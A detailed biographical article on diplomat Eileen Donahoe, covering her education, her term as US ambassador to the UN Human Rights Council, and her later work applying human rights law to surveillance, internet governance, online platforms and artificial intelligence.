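# Eileen Donahoe: A Professional Biography

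## What did Donahoe study and do before becoming a diplomat?

Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe is an American lawyer and former diplomat who works on human rights and digital technology. She was the first US ambassador to the United Nations Human Rights Council, serving from March 2010 to October 2013 according to the Potomac Officers Club, a membership organisation for government contractors. She then spent more than two years as director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch, a campaigning group that investigates abuses around the world. In March 2017 she became executive director of the Global Digital Policy Incubator, a Stanford University programme she co-founded on digital technology, democracy and human rights. From September 2023 to December 2024 she was the first US Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom. The State Department uses "digital freedom" to cover online freedoms,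 digital inclusion and the integrity of information.

The standards behind most of this work go back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Commission on Human Rights, a UN body of member states chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, drafted the Declaration. The rights it lists include freedom from torture, free expression, peaceful assembly and education. It is not a treaty, but states later wrote binding treaties that build on it.

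By 2006 the Commission had a bad reputation, largely because governments with poor human rights records won seats and used them to shield one another. The General Assembly replaced it that year with the Human Rights Council. The Council's 47 member states are responsible for promoting and protecting human rights around the world, as Stanford Lawyer, the law school's alumni magazine, explained in 2011. The General Assembly elects the members and can suspend one that commits gross and systematic violations. The Council debates, passes resolutions and sets up investigations, but it cannot compel a state to do anything. Special rapporteurs, independent experts whom the Council appoints to report on one right or one country, do much of its detailed work. The UN pays them no salary, and they can visit a country only if its government lets them in, so their influence comes mostly from what they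 publish.

### China, Harvard and Stanford

Donahoe graduated in 1981 from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where she majored in English and American studies, according to The Dartmouth's *Alum may be tapped for U.N. post* (2009). In her statement to the Senate committee that considered her nomination in 2009, *Testimony of Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe*, she said she also spent a semester in Blois, France, interned for one of the first elected members of the European Parliament, and began to learn Mandarin.

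After graduating, she moved to Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, and studied Mandarin at Nankai University in 1981 and 1982. Mao Zedong had died only five years earlier, and people still wore Mao suits. The Communist Party assigned her a minder who, she told Stanford Lawyer, regularly reminded her that he had "complete control over where I was and was not allowed to go". She remembered strongly disliking this, the first time a government had directly controlled basic things in her life.

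She then went to Harvard Divinity School and took a master's degree in theological studies in 1984. According to a profile by Harvard Divinity School (2017), she wanted to work through philosophical and moral questions, the biggest of which was "How do governments get to treat their citizens?" Donahoe gave these accounts in 2011 and 2014, when she already had a human rights career to explain, so hindsight may make the path from the minder in Tianjin to that question and on to Geneva look more direct than it was. In Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Alumni/Alumnae Council Announces 2014 Gomes Honorees* (2014), the announcement of an alumni award, she said that she had not taken a linear path, though she saw continuity in it.

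Early in 1984 Donahoe returned to study Chinese law in Shanghai, where she earned a certificate from East China Normal University. At some point she also worked at a law firm in Hong Kong. In the autumn of 1984 she entered Stanford, where she earned a law degree and a master's in East Asian studies in 1989. Her joint studies focused on political culture and the rule of law in China after Mao. The rule of law, the principle that those who govern must answer to the law like everyone else, was a current issue in China as the country rebuilt its courts and legal codes after the Cultural Revolution. An early publication, which Stanford Law School lists as *The Promise of Law for the Post-Mao Leadership in China*, examined how far that rebuilding might go. She was also a member of the *Stanford Law Review* and held a federal fellowship for foreign language and area studies.

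Donahoe studied law at Stanford; accounts that say Yale are wrong. The official biography in The White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts* (2009) and the US Mission in Geneva's *Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe, Former U.S. Ambassador to the Human Rights Council (2010-2013)* both name Stanford Law School, and Stanford Magazine's *The Dish* (2010) lists her among the university's 1989 law graduates.

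### Technology disputes at Fenwick & West

After law school, Donahoe first clerked for William H. Orrick, a federal judge in the Northern District of California. Clerks research the law for a judge and help draft opinions. She was then a teaching fellow at Stanford Law School before joining Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley law firm, as a litigation associate, a lawyer employed by the firm rather than a partner in it.

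At the firm she represented technology companies in intellectual property and commercial disputes. The official biographies give no dates for this work and name no client or case, so it can only be placed between her graduation in 1989 and the end of her doctorate in 2006. That leaves little to support the "vast experience" with technology clients that Harvard Divinity School credited to her. The lack of detail doesn't count against her either, since associates usually work under a partner's name and many disputes settle out of court. She knew the technology industry as a lawyer well before she took up the human rights questions that its products raise.

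Alongside her legal career, Donahoe worked with several human rights organisations, though the dates of this work are also unpublished. She researched the connection between human rights and US foreign policy for the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, now Human Rights First. For Amnesty International's Ginetta Sagan Fund, she worked on strategy for women's and children's rights. In her Senate testimony, she also mentioned working with International Defense and Aid for Southern Africa, a group that supported opponents of apartheid.

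### A dissertation on armed rescue

For her doctorate, Donahoe returned to the moral questions of her Harvard years, this time alongside a legal one. She studied humanitarian military intervention, in which outside states use armed force to stop a government from killing or brutalising its own people, or to stop atrocities that the government cannot or will not prevent.

The moral case for intervention starts from a duty to rescue. Someone who could stop a massacre without too great a sacrifice but stands by seems to do wrong, and a border between them and the victims does not obviously change that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* cites the philosopher Michael Walzer, who considered intervention as a response to acts "that shock the moral conscience of mankind". It also cites a tradition of restraint, including John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century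 argument for limiting intervention because self-government matters to a community.

The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. A state may defend itself against armed attack, and the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, may authorise force under Chapter VII. To do so, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. The Charter does not list the slaughter of a state's own citizens as a separate ground for force, so the law may forbid neighbouring states to use force to stop a government that is committing mass murder.

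Events in the 1990s had shown this conflict in practice. In Rwanda in 1994, outside powers failed to stop a genocide. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians without the Security Council's authorisation, and an independent international commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. That verdict is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about law, because it implies that governments may sometimes be right to break it.

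Chamberlain Donahoe (2006), in *Humanitarian military intervention*, argued that this split undermines the international rule of law on the use of force and makes humanitarian policy less effective and less consistent. She traced the split to analytic positivism, the school of legal thought that dominated the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Positivists hold that whether a rule is law depends on its source, not on whether it is just. In international law, the source that matters is the consent of sovereign states. Donahoe argued that the drafters of the Charter built that assumption into it, leaving the law with no place for the moral reasons that make rescue seem obligatory.

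Her remedy had a theoretical part and a practical one. Lawyers should stop relying on positivism to explain the law of humanitarian intervention and treat legality as inherently tied to ethical and humanitarian considerations. States should then write new rules:

- Sovereignty would be conditional, so that a state could not invoke it regardless of how it behaves.
- Atrocities with no effect beyond a country's borders would be enough to bring a case before the Security Council under Chapter VII.
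- An explicit ethical and practical basis would govern the Security Council's decisions to authorise humanitarian force.

The second proposal had some precedent. In 1992 the Security Council treated the human suffering in Somalia as a threat to international peace, and Donahoe's rule would have made the basis for such ad hoc decisions settled law. In 2005, a year before the dissertation, world leaders at the UN accepted in principle a responsibility to protect populations from genocide and similar crimes.

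A serious positivist objection is that aggressors often claim humanitarian motives, and a ban that does not depend on anyone's moral judgement is harder to abuse. Donahoe's proposals partly address this objection because they work through the Security Council and do not invite states to act alone. But they leave the veto in place. Clearer grounds for authorisation might embarrass a permanent member that blocks a rescue, but would not stop it from doing so, and the moral duty would still conflict with the legal ban.

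Accounts of Donahoe's doctorate differ on the dissertation's title and the degree's date. The catalogued title sets the "ethical imperative" against the rule of law, while official biographies give "moral imperative". Stanford Magazine still called Donahoe a doctoral candidate in 2010, but the catalogue entry and the White House both date the dissertation to 2006. *Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe to be nominated US ambassador to UN Human Rights*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, also places the degree before a fellowship that began in 2006.

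Donahoe's doctorate is from the Graduate Theological Union, a consortium of seminaries that grants its own doctorates. Its *PhD FAQ* describes it as "a private institution, separate and independent of UC Berkeley", though the two are neighbours and share courses and libraries. World Movement for Democracy's *Eileen Donahoe* (2018) wrongly attributes the doctorate to the University of California, Berkeley, and the White House wrongly called the school "the University of California's Graduate Theological Union".

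The Graduate Theological Union and Berkeley are also formally linked, which explains how the mistake arises. The *GTU/UC Berkeley Cross-Registration Agreement* allows the Union's doctoral students to enter a Cooperative Program if Berkeley's Graduate Division approves them. Berkeley admits these students for course work only, "not for a UCB degree", and they are expected to have a Berkeley professor on their dissertation committee. The biography by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation describes Donahoe's doctorate as coming from this programme. Her degree, in ethics and social theory, is therefore from the Union, although she could take courses at Berkeley.

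### From Stanford to the nomination

In 2006 and 2007 Donahoe was a visiting scholar at that Stanford center, a research institute on war, weapons and international order whose members included former defence secretary William Perry. She stayed on as an affiliated scholar and worked on the norms governing the use of force, UN reform and the international rule of law. She testified to the senators that the center expected scholarship to be relevant to policy, and that this had led her to look for ways to improve international debate on whether and when to use force for humanitarian purposes.

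In the same years she became a major fundraiser for Barack Obama. Capitol Weekly reported early in 2007 that Obama's first official in-person fundraiser in the San Francisco Bay Area would take place at her house on 19 February. The event raised $453,000, Dave Boyce wrote in the local *Almanac* in November 2009. Donahoe also chaired the National Women for Obama Finance Committee. According to The Dartmouth, she reportedly raised $500,000 or more over the whole campaign, a total that may include the $453,000.

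Such sums often preceded an ambassadorship. More than two years into Obama's presidency, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, counted 24 ambassadorial nominees who had raised money from other donors for his campaign. Fourteen of them had each raised at least half a million dollars. Under a 1980 federal law, political contributions should not be a factor in choosing ambassadors, but presidents of both parties have largely ignored it. The White House replied that being a donor did not get anyone a job or rule anyone out.

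This pattern suggests that fundraising helped Donahoe get noticed, but it doesn't show why she was nominated. Her official biographies list no earlier diplomatic post, but her doctorate on the UN's rules for using force and her several years of research on UN reform suited this one in particular. Scott Sagan, co-director of the Stanford center, said he could think of no one more qualified. This was praise from a colleague, but one who knew her research.

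The job was new. George W. Bush's administration had declined to seek a seat on the Human Rights Council and had withheld part of its UN dues in protest. Obama reversed course on 31 March 2009, and on 12 May the General Assembly elected the United States to a three-year term. By July the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* was reporting that Donahoe would get a post in Geneva, but a spokesman for the US mission there called the reports unsubstantiated. On 9 November 2009 the White House announced that Obama would nominate her as US representative to the Human Rights Council, with the rank of ambassador. She had her Senate hearing on 1 December, and the Senate confirmed her in March 2010.

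## What did Donahoe promise and achieve at the UN Human Rights Council?

In 2006 the United States was one of only four states to vote against creating the Council that Donahoe would later join. The Bush administration had wanted candidates to need a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly, which would have made it harder for abusive governments to win seats. The Assembly required only a majority of its members. Donahoe gave Stanford Lawyer a broader explanation, saying that officials doubted the US could reach its goals through the UN, and especially through a body that had inherited its predecessor's reputation. She was an Obama appointee describing the Bush position, but her account fits how the administration voted.

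Obama's officials saw the same defects as a reason to join. In written testimony to the Senate, Donahoe argued that a member could do more than an outsider to redirect the Council's work. She added that the Council's decisions influence the rest of the UN's human rights system, so a badly run Council does damage there too.

### The Senate hearing

On 1 December 2009, senators asked Donahoe how this would work. UN Watch, a Geneva campaign group and persistent critic of the Council's treatment of Israel, published a partial transcript in *U.S. nominee to UN rights council pledges to eliminate anti-Israel agenda item* (2009). Benjamin Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, noted that half of the Council's twelve special meetings had concerned Israel. He worried that sending an ambassador would lend the Council prestige it had not earned, and wanted the US to be ready to leave if reform failed. Donahoe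 said she completely agreed. James Risch, an Idaho Republican, said the focus on Israel disgusted him. Ted Kaufman, the Democrat chairing the hearing, supported joining but struggled to see how anyone could bring credibility to a body with so many abusers on it.

Cardin also objected to Donahoe's written wording that the Council "has been criticized for its anti-Israel bias". He wanted her to say outright that the Council was biased, and she did. Israel was the only country with a standing item on the Council's agenda, item 7, which covers Israel and the Palestinian territories. "That's a problem," she said. "We will work to get rid of that." She told the senators that the Council had passed more than 20 resolutions on Israel since 2006, more than on all other countries combined.

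She also promised to put the worst abusers on the agenda, to improve the membership by recruiting better candidates and lobbying against bad ones, and to weaken the habit of voting in blocs. She named Iran and Zimbabwe as candidates the US would keep opposing. She was vaguer on China. When Kaufman complained that human rights kept falling to the bottom of the US list of priorities in talks with China, Donahoe replied that she wished she could persuade the Chinese government that embracing human rights more fully would strengthen it.

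### A rapporteur on assembly and association

The first big result came on 30 September 2010, six months after she took up the post, when the Council created a special rapporteur on the rights to freedom of peaceful assembly and of association for an initial three years. No existing rapporteur dealt specifically with governments that ban protests or shut down charities and trade unions.

The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, as it does many of its texts. Any member can demand a vote, but if none does, the president declares the text adopted, and governments can still put objections on record. According to UN Geneva's press summary of the meeting, *Council Establishes Mandate on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly and Association* (2010), China objected that the new post would duplicate the work of the International Labour Organization and declined to join the consensus. Pakistan dissociated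 itself, and Russia and Libya called the post unnecessary.

Donahoe told Stanford Lawyer that people had expected China and others to block the proposal, but that its opponents never called for a vote because they could see they would lose. That is plausible, since more than 60 states had sponsored the text. The magazine also credited her with proposing the mandate and leading the effort to pass it. The UN summary confirms that she presented it to the Council alongside the Maldives, but the claim that she led the effort comes from a profile based on an interview with her. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which worked on the resolution, described a wider effort in *UN Human Rights Council passes resolution on Freedom of Assembly and Association* (2010). The US, the Maldives, the Czech Republic, Indonesia, Lithuania, Mexico and Nigeria introduced the text together. The Council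 renewed the mandate in September 2013, shortly before Donahoe left.

### Iran, religion and Libya

On 24 March 2011 the Council voted 22 to 7, with 14 abstentions, to appoint a special rapporteur on Iran. Donahoe called this the first single-country mandate the Council had created since it began work. The UN secretary-general had just reported executions of minors, torture and amputations in Iran. PBS (2011) reported that Sweden, the United States, Zambia, Moldova, Panama and Macedonia submitted the resolution. Donahoe and Sweden's ambassador, Jan Knutsson, introduced it.

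Iran's ambassador accused the United States of being the main organiser, which is evidence of the American role from someone with no wish to flatter Donahoe. The International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran's *Human Rights Council Votes 22 to 7 to Establish Special Rapporteur* (2011) instead stressed two years of intense work by human rights advocates. Brazil's vote shows what persuaded some undecided countries. Its ambassador recalled that Brazil had stopped supporting scrutiny of Iran in 2001 because Tehran promised to cooperate, and that Iran had admitted no UN rapporteur since late 2005. Iran then refused entry to the first holder of the new post, Ahmed Shaheed, who had to work from interviews and documents gathered abroad.

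The same day, the Council changed its approach to religious intolerance. For twelve years the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, a group of 57 states, had won majorities for resolutions against "defamation of religion". Western governments objected that human rights belong to people, and that a ban on insulting a religion would help justify blasphemy laws. The new resolution, 16/18, condemned stereotyping, discrimination and violence against people because of their beliefs. The Council adopted it without a vote. Vatican Radio's *UN Human Rights Council approves resolution on religious tolerance* (2011) described the change as a shift from protecting beliefs to protecting believers.

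Pakistan introduced the text for the Islamic states, and its ambassador insisted that it did not replace the defamation resolution, according to the UN's summary of the meeting, UN Geneva (2011). In practice it did, because the group stopped introducing the old text. "We finally broke through", Donahoe told Stanford Lawyer, but the evidence for how much the United States contributed is largely her own account. At the meeting she thanked the ambassadors of Pakistan and Britain. The dispute returned in 2023, when, after public burnings of the Quran in Sweden, the Council passed a resolution from Pakistan urging states to prosecute advocacy of religious hatred, despite American and European votes against it.

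Donahoe contributed less to Libya's suspension than to the other results. Muammar Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters in February 2011, while Libya was a member of the Council. At a special session on 25 February, Donahoe said that Libya's continued presence undermined the Council's core mission. The members agreed unanimously to send investigators and to recommend suspension. China Daily (2011) reported that Britain, France, Belgium and other European states had pushed for the suspension, which needed a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. Lebanon led the move there, with 72 co-sponsors according to Human Rights Watch (2011), and Susan Rice, the US ambassador in New York, spoke for the United States. On 1 March the Assembly suspended Libya by acclamation, the first time it had suspended a Council member. In September, after rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, the Council recommended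 restoring Libya's seat.

### The 2012 internet resolution

Donahoe's best-known result at the Council is resolution 20/8 of 5 July 2012, the Council's first on human rights and the internet. The UN Human Rights Council's *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2012) has five operative paragraphs. In the first, the Council declared that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online", particularly freedom of expression. In the others, it recognised the global and open internet as a driver of development, called on states to promote access, encouraged its rapporteurs to take these issues into account, and decided to return to the subject.

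The rule applies existing law to the internet rather than creating a new right. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects expression across borders and through any medium. Governments may restrict it only by law, and only when necessary for certain purposes, such as national security or the protection of other people's reputations. A government that jails a blogger therefore has to meet the same test as if the blogger had handed out leaflets. The resolution itself is not binding, and its legal weight comes from the treaty, which China has signed but never ratified.

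Sweden did the most to bring about the resolution. In June 2011 it had read the Council a statement on the same principle, with the support of 40 countries, including the United States, Brazil and India. Donahoe was working on a related idea, and in March 2011 her team hosted a conference in Geneva on extending freedom of assembly to the internet. The day after the resolution was adopted, Markus Kummer of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's development, told colleagues that Sweden was the "key driver", supported by a core group of the United States, Brazil, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey (Kummer 2012, *UN Human Rights Council Resolution on Internet*). Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, also named Sweden as the main sponsor, although she had good reason to claim the credit for Washington (Clinton 2012, *Hillary Clinton Commends Human Rights Council Resolution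 on Internet Protection*).

The other sponsors mattered because a purely Western text would have been easier to dismiss. Tunisians had overthrown their president in 2011 with the help of social media, and their ambassador spoke from that experience. Sweden, Tunisia and Brazil introduced the resolution in the chamber. Of the six core states, only the United States and Nigeria held seats on the Council that summer, so Donahoe was one of two ambassadors in the group who could have voted for it. She also presented the result to the press, but accounts that say she led the whole effort overstate her role.

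Governments that censor the internet went along with the resolution largely because of what its drafters left out. Nicolas Seidler, an Internet Society adviser who sat in on the drafting sessions, explained in *The United Nations Human Rights Council and the Internet Society* (2012) that the core group deliberately kept the text general to win the widest support. A few countries wanted it to mention limits on free expression for the sake of security or social order. The drafters refused, even though human rights law does allow some limits. China, Russia, Pakistan and South Africa were among the states that then declined to sponsor it, and Kummer thought this refusal was probably the reason. The final text was short, set no deadlines, named no country and did not mention censorship.

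The text also had too much support for opponents to defeat it. By Donahoe's count, reported in AFP's *Human Rights Council backs Internet freedom* (2012), it had 85 co-sponsors, including 30 Council members, and a majority of the full Council is 24. China could have forced a vote, as with the assembly mandate, but it would have lost and looked isolated.

Donahoe was more hopeful. She told Reuters that China's decision was a significant move in its thinking and must reflect an awareness that every economy now depended on the internet, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. The text's emphasis on development probably did make it easier to accept. But China's diplomat, Xia Jingge, said in the same debate that the free flow of information depended on its "safe flow", and warned of gambling, pornography and hacking. That week, China was blocking Bloomberg's news sites after a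 story about the wealth of the vice-president's relatives. China seems to have accepted the sentence but interpreted it in its own way.

Cuba also joined the consensus, but complained that most people had no internet access and that a single country controlled the network. The complaint about control had some basis. At Donahoe's confirmation hearing, Betty King, nominated as US ambassador to the UN's other Geneva bodies, had listed "the preservation of U.S. control of the Internet" among American aims. Donahoe told NPR that governments often raised this issue as a ploy because they wanted to censor. She also conceded that the United States sometimes struggled with the internet's openness, for instance over WikiLeaks.

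The resolution's official text is marked "Adopted without a vote", and the UN's press summary, UN Geneva's *Council Appoints a Special Rapporteur on Belarus, Adopts 12 Resolutions* (2012), also reports this. No member blocked the resolution, but this is weaker support than 47 governments voting yes. News reports differed. NPR's *U.N. Human Rights Council Backs Internet Freedom* (Sydell, 2012) attributed to Donahoe the statement that the 47 members "each voted" for it, and *Human Rights Council passes resolution to protect Internet speech* (2012), from the legal news service JURIST, reported that all 47 approved it. *Internet freedom* (2012), from the German broadcaster DW, reported 71 votes in favour, with China, Russia and India against, which cannot be right because the Council has only 47 votes and India co-sponsored the resolution.

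Donahoe called the outcome "momentous", but others were less sure. The German activist Markus Beckedahl told DW that the text left too much room for interpretation and should have condemned every form of censorship. DW's Asia director, Mathias von Hein, expected Chinese dissidents to cite it, but noted that the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo was still serving an eleven-year sentence for a manifesto published online. The legal scholar Susan Crawford suggested to NPR that a company under pressure to censor could cite the resolution as a UN standard when bargaining with a government. The resolution has lasted best as a principle to build on. The Council has returned to it repeatedly, condemning deliberate internet shutdowns in 2016, and Donahoe later applied the same reasoning to AI.

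### The pledges and what came of them

Item 7 is still on the agenda. The best chance to remove it came early in Donahoe's term, when the Council reviewed its own working methods, but the review ended in March 2011 with the agenda unchanged. The United States then voted against the outcome in the General Assembly and lost by 154 to 4. As the review was ending, the Council passed a resolution under item 7 on the Golan Heights, Syrian territory that Israel occupies, by 29 votes to 1. The United States cast the only vote against, and the European members abstained. Donahoe had promised to work for the item's removal, but headlines reported this as a promise to achieve it, which was never in her power.

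She had more success getting serious abuses onto the agenda. Besides the Iran mandate and the Libya inquiry, the Council set up an inquiry on Syria in 2011, a rapporteur on Belarus in 2012 and an inquiry on North Korea in 2013. The US mission's profile, *Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe, Former U.S. Ambassador to the Human Rights Council*, presents the action on Iran, Libya, Syria and Côte d'Ivoire as part of the record of the first American term, but does not describe Donahoe's role in each case. She had less success with powerful states, and the Council passed no resolution on China, the country Kaufman had asked about.

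The results on membership were mixed. Iran dropped its bid for a seat in April 2010 and Syria did the same a year later, both under heavy diplomatic pressure. But Libya won a seat in May 2010, two months after Donahoe's confirmation, with 155 votes in a secret ballot, as Naharnet's *U.N. Human Rights Council Recommends Libya Exclusion, Decides to Probe Violations* noted. UN Watch, which had campaigned against Gaddafi's government for months, complained in *Victory for Human Rights* (2011) that the Council's members had stayed silent until the killings of February 2011. In November 2013, weeks after Donahoe left, the General Assembly elected China, Cuba, Russia and Saudi Arabia to the Council.

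Countries broke with their blocs on some votes but not on others. Pakistan spoke against the Iran mandate on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, but only three of its members voted no, according to the roll call in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Creates Mandate on Iran* (2011). Ten abstained, and Senegal and the Maldives voted yes. That same morning, however, a Russian resolution on "traditional values" passed by 24 votes to 14, though the American delegation feared it could excuse abuses of women and minorities. Donahoe did not claim to have ended bloc voting. "The ideological, regional block mentality is so boring and so dated," she told Stanford Lawyer in 2011. She said governments shield their neighbours, and often more distant states, because they fear being criticised next.

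By then Republicans had won the House of Representatives, and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the new chair of its Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted the United States to leave the Council. Donahoe saw it as part of her job to convince critics of engagement that the time, money and political capital spent there had been "well worth it".

Sweden's role is a good objection to that defence. It led on the internet resolution and introduced the Iran text with Donahoe, yet it had no seat on the Council in either year. The Iran mandate also passed by a margin of fifteen, so it did not need the American vote. The value of a seat would have to lie in the bargaining before a vote, when a member can trade support and threaten to call a ballot. Public documents show little of this bargaining, and for much of it Donahoe's own testimony is the only evidence. The case for membership is strongest on the assembly mandate,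 where the United States took a leading role from the start and opponents gave way because they knew they would lose a vote.

### American membership after 2013

The United States won a second term in November 2012 and served until the end of 2015, when the limit of two consecutive terms required it to leave for a year. It returned in January 2017. In June 2018, halfway through that term, the Trump administration withdrew, making the United States the first country to give up a seat voluntarily. The administration's reasons included item 7 and the presence of abusive governments, both of which Donahoe had promised the senators she would address.

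Joe Biden re-engaged with the Council in February 2021, a decision Donahoe publicly supported, and the US won a seat for 2022 to 2024. It did not seek another term, so it had no seat to vacate when Donald Trump ordered a new withdrawal on 4 February 2025. The order instead ended American participation as an observer. That November the US did not attend the Council's periodic review of the US human rights record, a review every UN member undergoes. As of December 2026 the US remains outside the Council.

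## How did Donahoe come to apply human rights law to the internet and AI?

Donahoe left Geneva in October 2013, four months after newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). As ambassador, she had helped persuade the Human Rights Council that people have the same rights online as offline. At Human Rights Watch, she could say publicly that her own government was violating those rights.

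As director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch, Donahoe represented the organization on foreign policy, with an emphasis on digital rights, cybersecurity and internet governance, according to her profile at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Her biographies give no exact dates for the job, but she held it by May 2014, when ISHR, a Geneva group that supports human rights campaigners, appointed her to its board. She still held it in the summer of 2015.

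### Surveillance and encryption

In *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a late December 2014 article in Just Security, Donahoe listed the NSA's bulk surveillance of Americans alongside Turkey's ban on Twitter and an Iranian death sentence for a Facebook post. She thought mass surveillance harmed freedom of expression and assembly as well as privacy, because people who know that someone can track everything they do become careful about what they say, where they go and whom they meet.

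Donahoe wanted the Council to appoint a special rapporteur on privacy at its next session. Human Rights Watch (2014) had joined other groups in asking for the same post that April. The Council created it in March 2015, but in June 2017 Human Rights Watch (2017) was still complaining to the rapporteur about Executive Order 12333, under which American agencies intercept foreigners' communications abroad without a judge's approval.

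Donahoe also opposed back doors in encryption, deliberate weaknesses that let an intelligence agency or the police read scrambled messages. She argued that they damage national security as well as human rights. Governments, companies and activists rely on the same networks and standards, so an agency that weakens them to watch its targets exposes everyone else to attack, and other governments then copy the technique. The argument is strong against weakening encryption for everybody, but weaker when a detective has a warrant for one suspect's phone and no other way to read it, a case she did not discuss.

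### Internet governance and the security of persons

Donahoe also defended the "multistakeholder" model of running the internet, in which engineers, companies, academics and campaign groups share decisions with governments. The best-known example is ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names and numbers so that an address leads to the same place everywhere. China preferred "internet sovereignty", under which each government controls the network, data and content within its borders. Donahoe argued that governments were badly placed to make decisions alone about a network that others had largely built.

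In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a global meeting that endorsed the multistakeholder model and human rights principles for the internet. The NETmundial Initiative was then set up to put the meeting's conclusions into practice. On 30 June 2015 its council elected five co-chairs, one each from government, business, civil society, the technical community and academia, according to CircleID's *Quintett Leads Net Mundial Initiative (NMI)* (2015). Donahoe served alongside Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Fadi Chehadé, the head of ICANN. Christoph Steck, in *NETmundial Initiative defines its scope and activities*, praised an exchange on human rights with China's internet minister, Lu Wei, who also sat on the council. The initiative's first products were only trial versions of a map for sharing information and a website for collaborating on proposals.

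By about 2017, Donahoe judged in *Governance Challenges in the Global Digital Ecosystem* that the moment had passed. Fear of cyberattacks had led governments to reassert control, Brazil had turned to its own political troubles, and the Trump administration had not taken up the cause. But one change helped her case. In October 2016, the United States gave up its remaining stewardship of ICANN's numbering functions, which removed part of the basis for Cuba's 2012 complaint that one country controlled the internet.

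Donahoe also joined a cybersecurity working group set up in 2014 by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that cooperate to support human rights on the internet. The working group wrote a definition of cybersecurity that retained engineers' usual aims of keeping information available, confidential and intact, but made their purpose "the security of persons both online and offline". By this definition, a dissident whose government secretly reads her email is insecure even if the network works perfectly. Donahoe and Maurer explained in *Why Do We Need a New Definition for Cybersecurity?* that they wanted policymakers to stop treating rights and security as a trade-off.

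The group published its recommendations in October 2016. The Freedom Online Coalition endorsed them, as did the United States, Canada, the software maker Mozilla and several campaign groups, according to the coalition's *WG1 launches recommendations on human rights based approaches to cybersecurity* (2016). The endorsements seem to have required little of governments. Donahoe wrote soon afterwards that the coalition's influence had "waned" and that its members were struggling to bring their own practices into line with human rights.

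### The Stanford incubator and disinformation

Donahoe co-founded the Global Digital Policy Incubator and directed it from March 2017 until September 2023, when she took leave to join the State Department. The political scientist Larry Diamond was its principal investigator, the academic responsible for the programme. The incubator brought together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to work out how existing international law applies to digital technology and to develop norms and policies based on that law.

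Its most concrete work was Tech Camp, a multi-day training course it ran with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, one of the groups behind the Council's 2010 resolution on assembly. Campaigners met engineers and policy experts, studied surveillance, disinformation and data protection, and planned how to improve internet laws in their own countries. By September 2023, the camps had trained 86 people from 51 countries and awarded 13 grants, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy* (2023). The institute did not report whether any of those countries changed a law as a result.

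Much of Donahoe's own writing in these years concerned online platforms. She argued that companies such as Facebook effectively governed public debate through their terms of service and algorithms, with no formal accountability to the public. But she distrusted government control of content even more. She cited civil society's criticism of a German bill to impose steep fines on platforms that failed to remove illegal content within 24 hours. A company that can be fined only for leaving posts up has good reason to delete lawful ones when in doubt.

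Donahoe wanted platforms to fight disinformation with better algorithms rather than censorship. In August 2020, she argued in *The Hill* that they should use their own freedom of expression to protect democracy. A platform can attach a warning to a false claim about voting, or stop recommending it, without a government order. In 2024, the US Supreme Court gave this view some legal support when a majority described a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. However, Donahoe's solution gives more discretion to companies that she considered unaccountable. She therefore needed standards for private companies as well as governments, and she found them in human rights law.

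### The case against relying on ethics codes

Donahoe and Megan MacDuffee Metzger, the incubator's associate director for research, made this argument for AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights" (2019), published in the *Journal of Democracy*. They began with people's fears of biased decisions, lost privacy, lost jobs and state surveillance through facial recognition. They also worried about accountability, because officials were starting to rely on systems whose reasoning they did not understand.

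Companies and researchers were already writing ethical principles for AI. Google and Microsoft had their own, and groups such as the Partnership on AI were working on shared ones. Donahoe and Metzger welcomed these efforts but thought each covered only part of the problem. None had worldwide support, and a code has little influence on a company or government that didn't help write it. For example, a firm's promise not to sell facial recognition to the police doesn't bind its competitors or set rules for the police.

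They proposed using human rights law instead, for four reasons:

- It starts from human dignity, so anyone assessing an AI system has to begin with its effects on people.
- It covers fair procedures as well as freedoms such as privacy and expression.
- It sets out what governments and companies are each responsible for.
- Governments around the world have already accepted it, at least in principle.

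To support the claim about coverage, they matched articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to problems with AI.

| Articles | Rights | Problems with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal treatment without discrimination | Biased data and unfair automated decisions |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Autonomous weapons that escape human control, and a race to build them |
| 8 to 11 | Effective remedy and due process | Opaque decisions for which nobody answers |
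| 12 | Privacy | Loss of control over personal data |
| 19 | Free expression and access to information | Algorithms that moderate posts and choose what people see |
| 20 and 21 | Assembly, association and political participation | Harm to civic groups and democratic processes |
| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Workers who lose their jobs to automation |

Human rights law fits the problems AI raises most closely on discrimination and due process, where courts have long experience. It fits least well on work, because a right to work gives governments a reason to help people who lose their jobs to automation but doesn't settle whether to slow the automation, retrain the workers or pay them.

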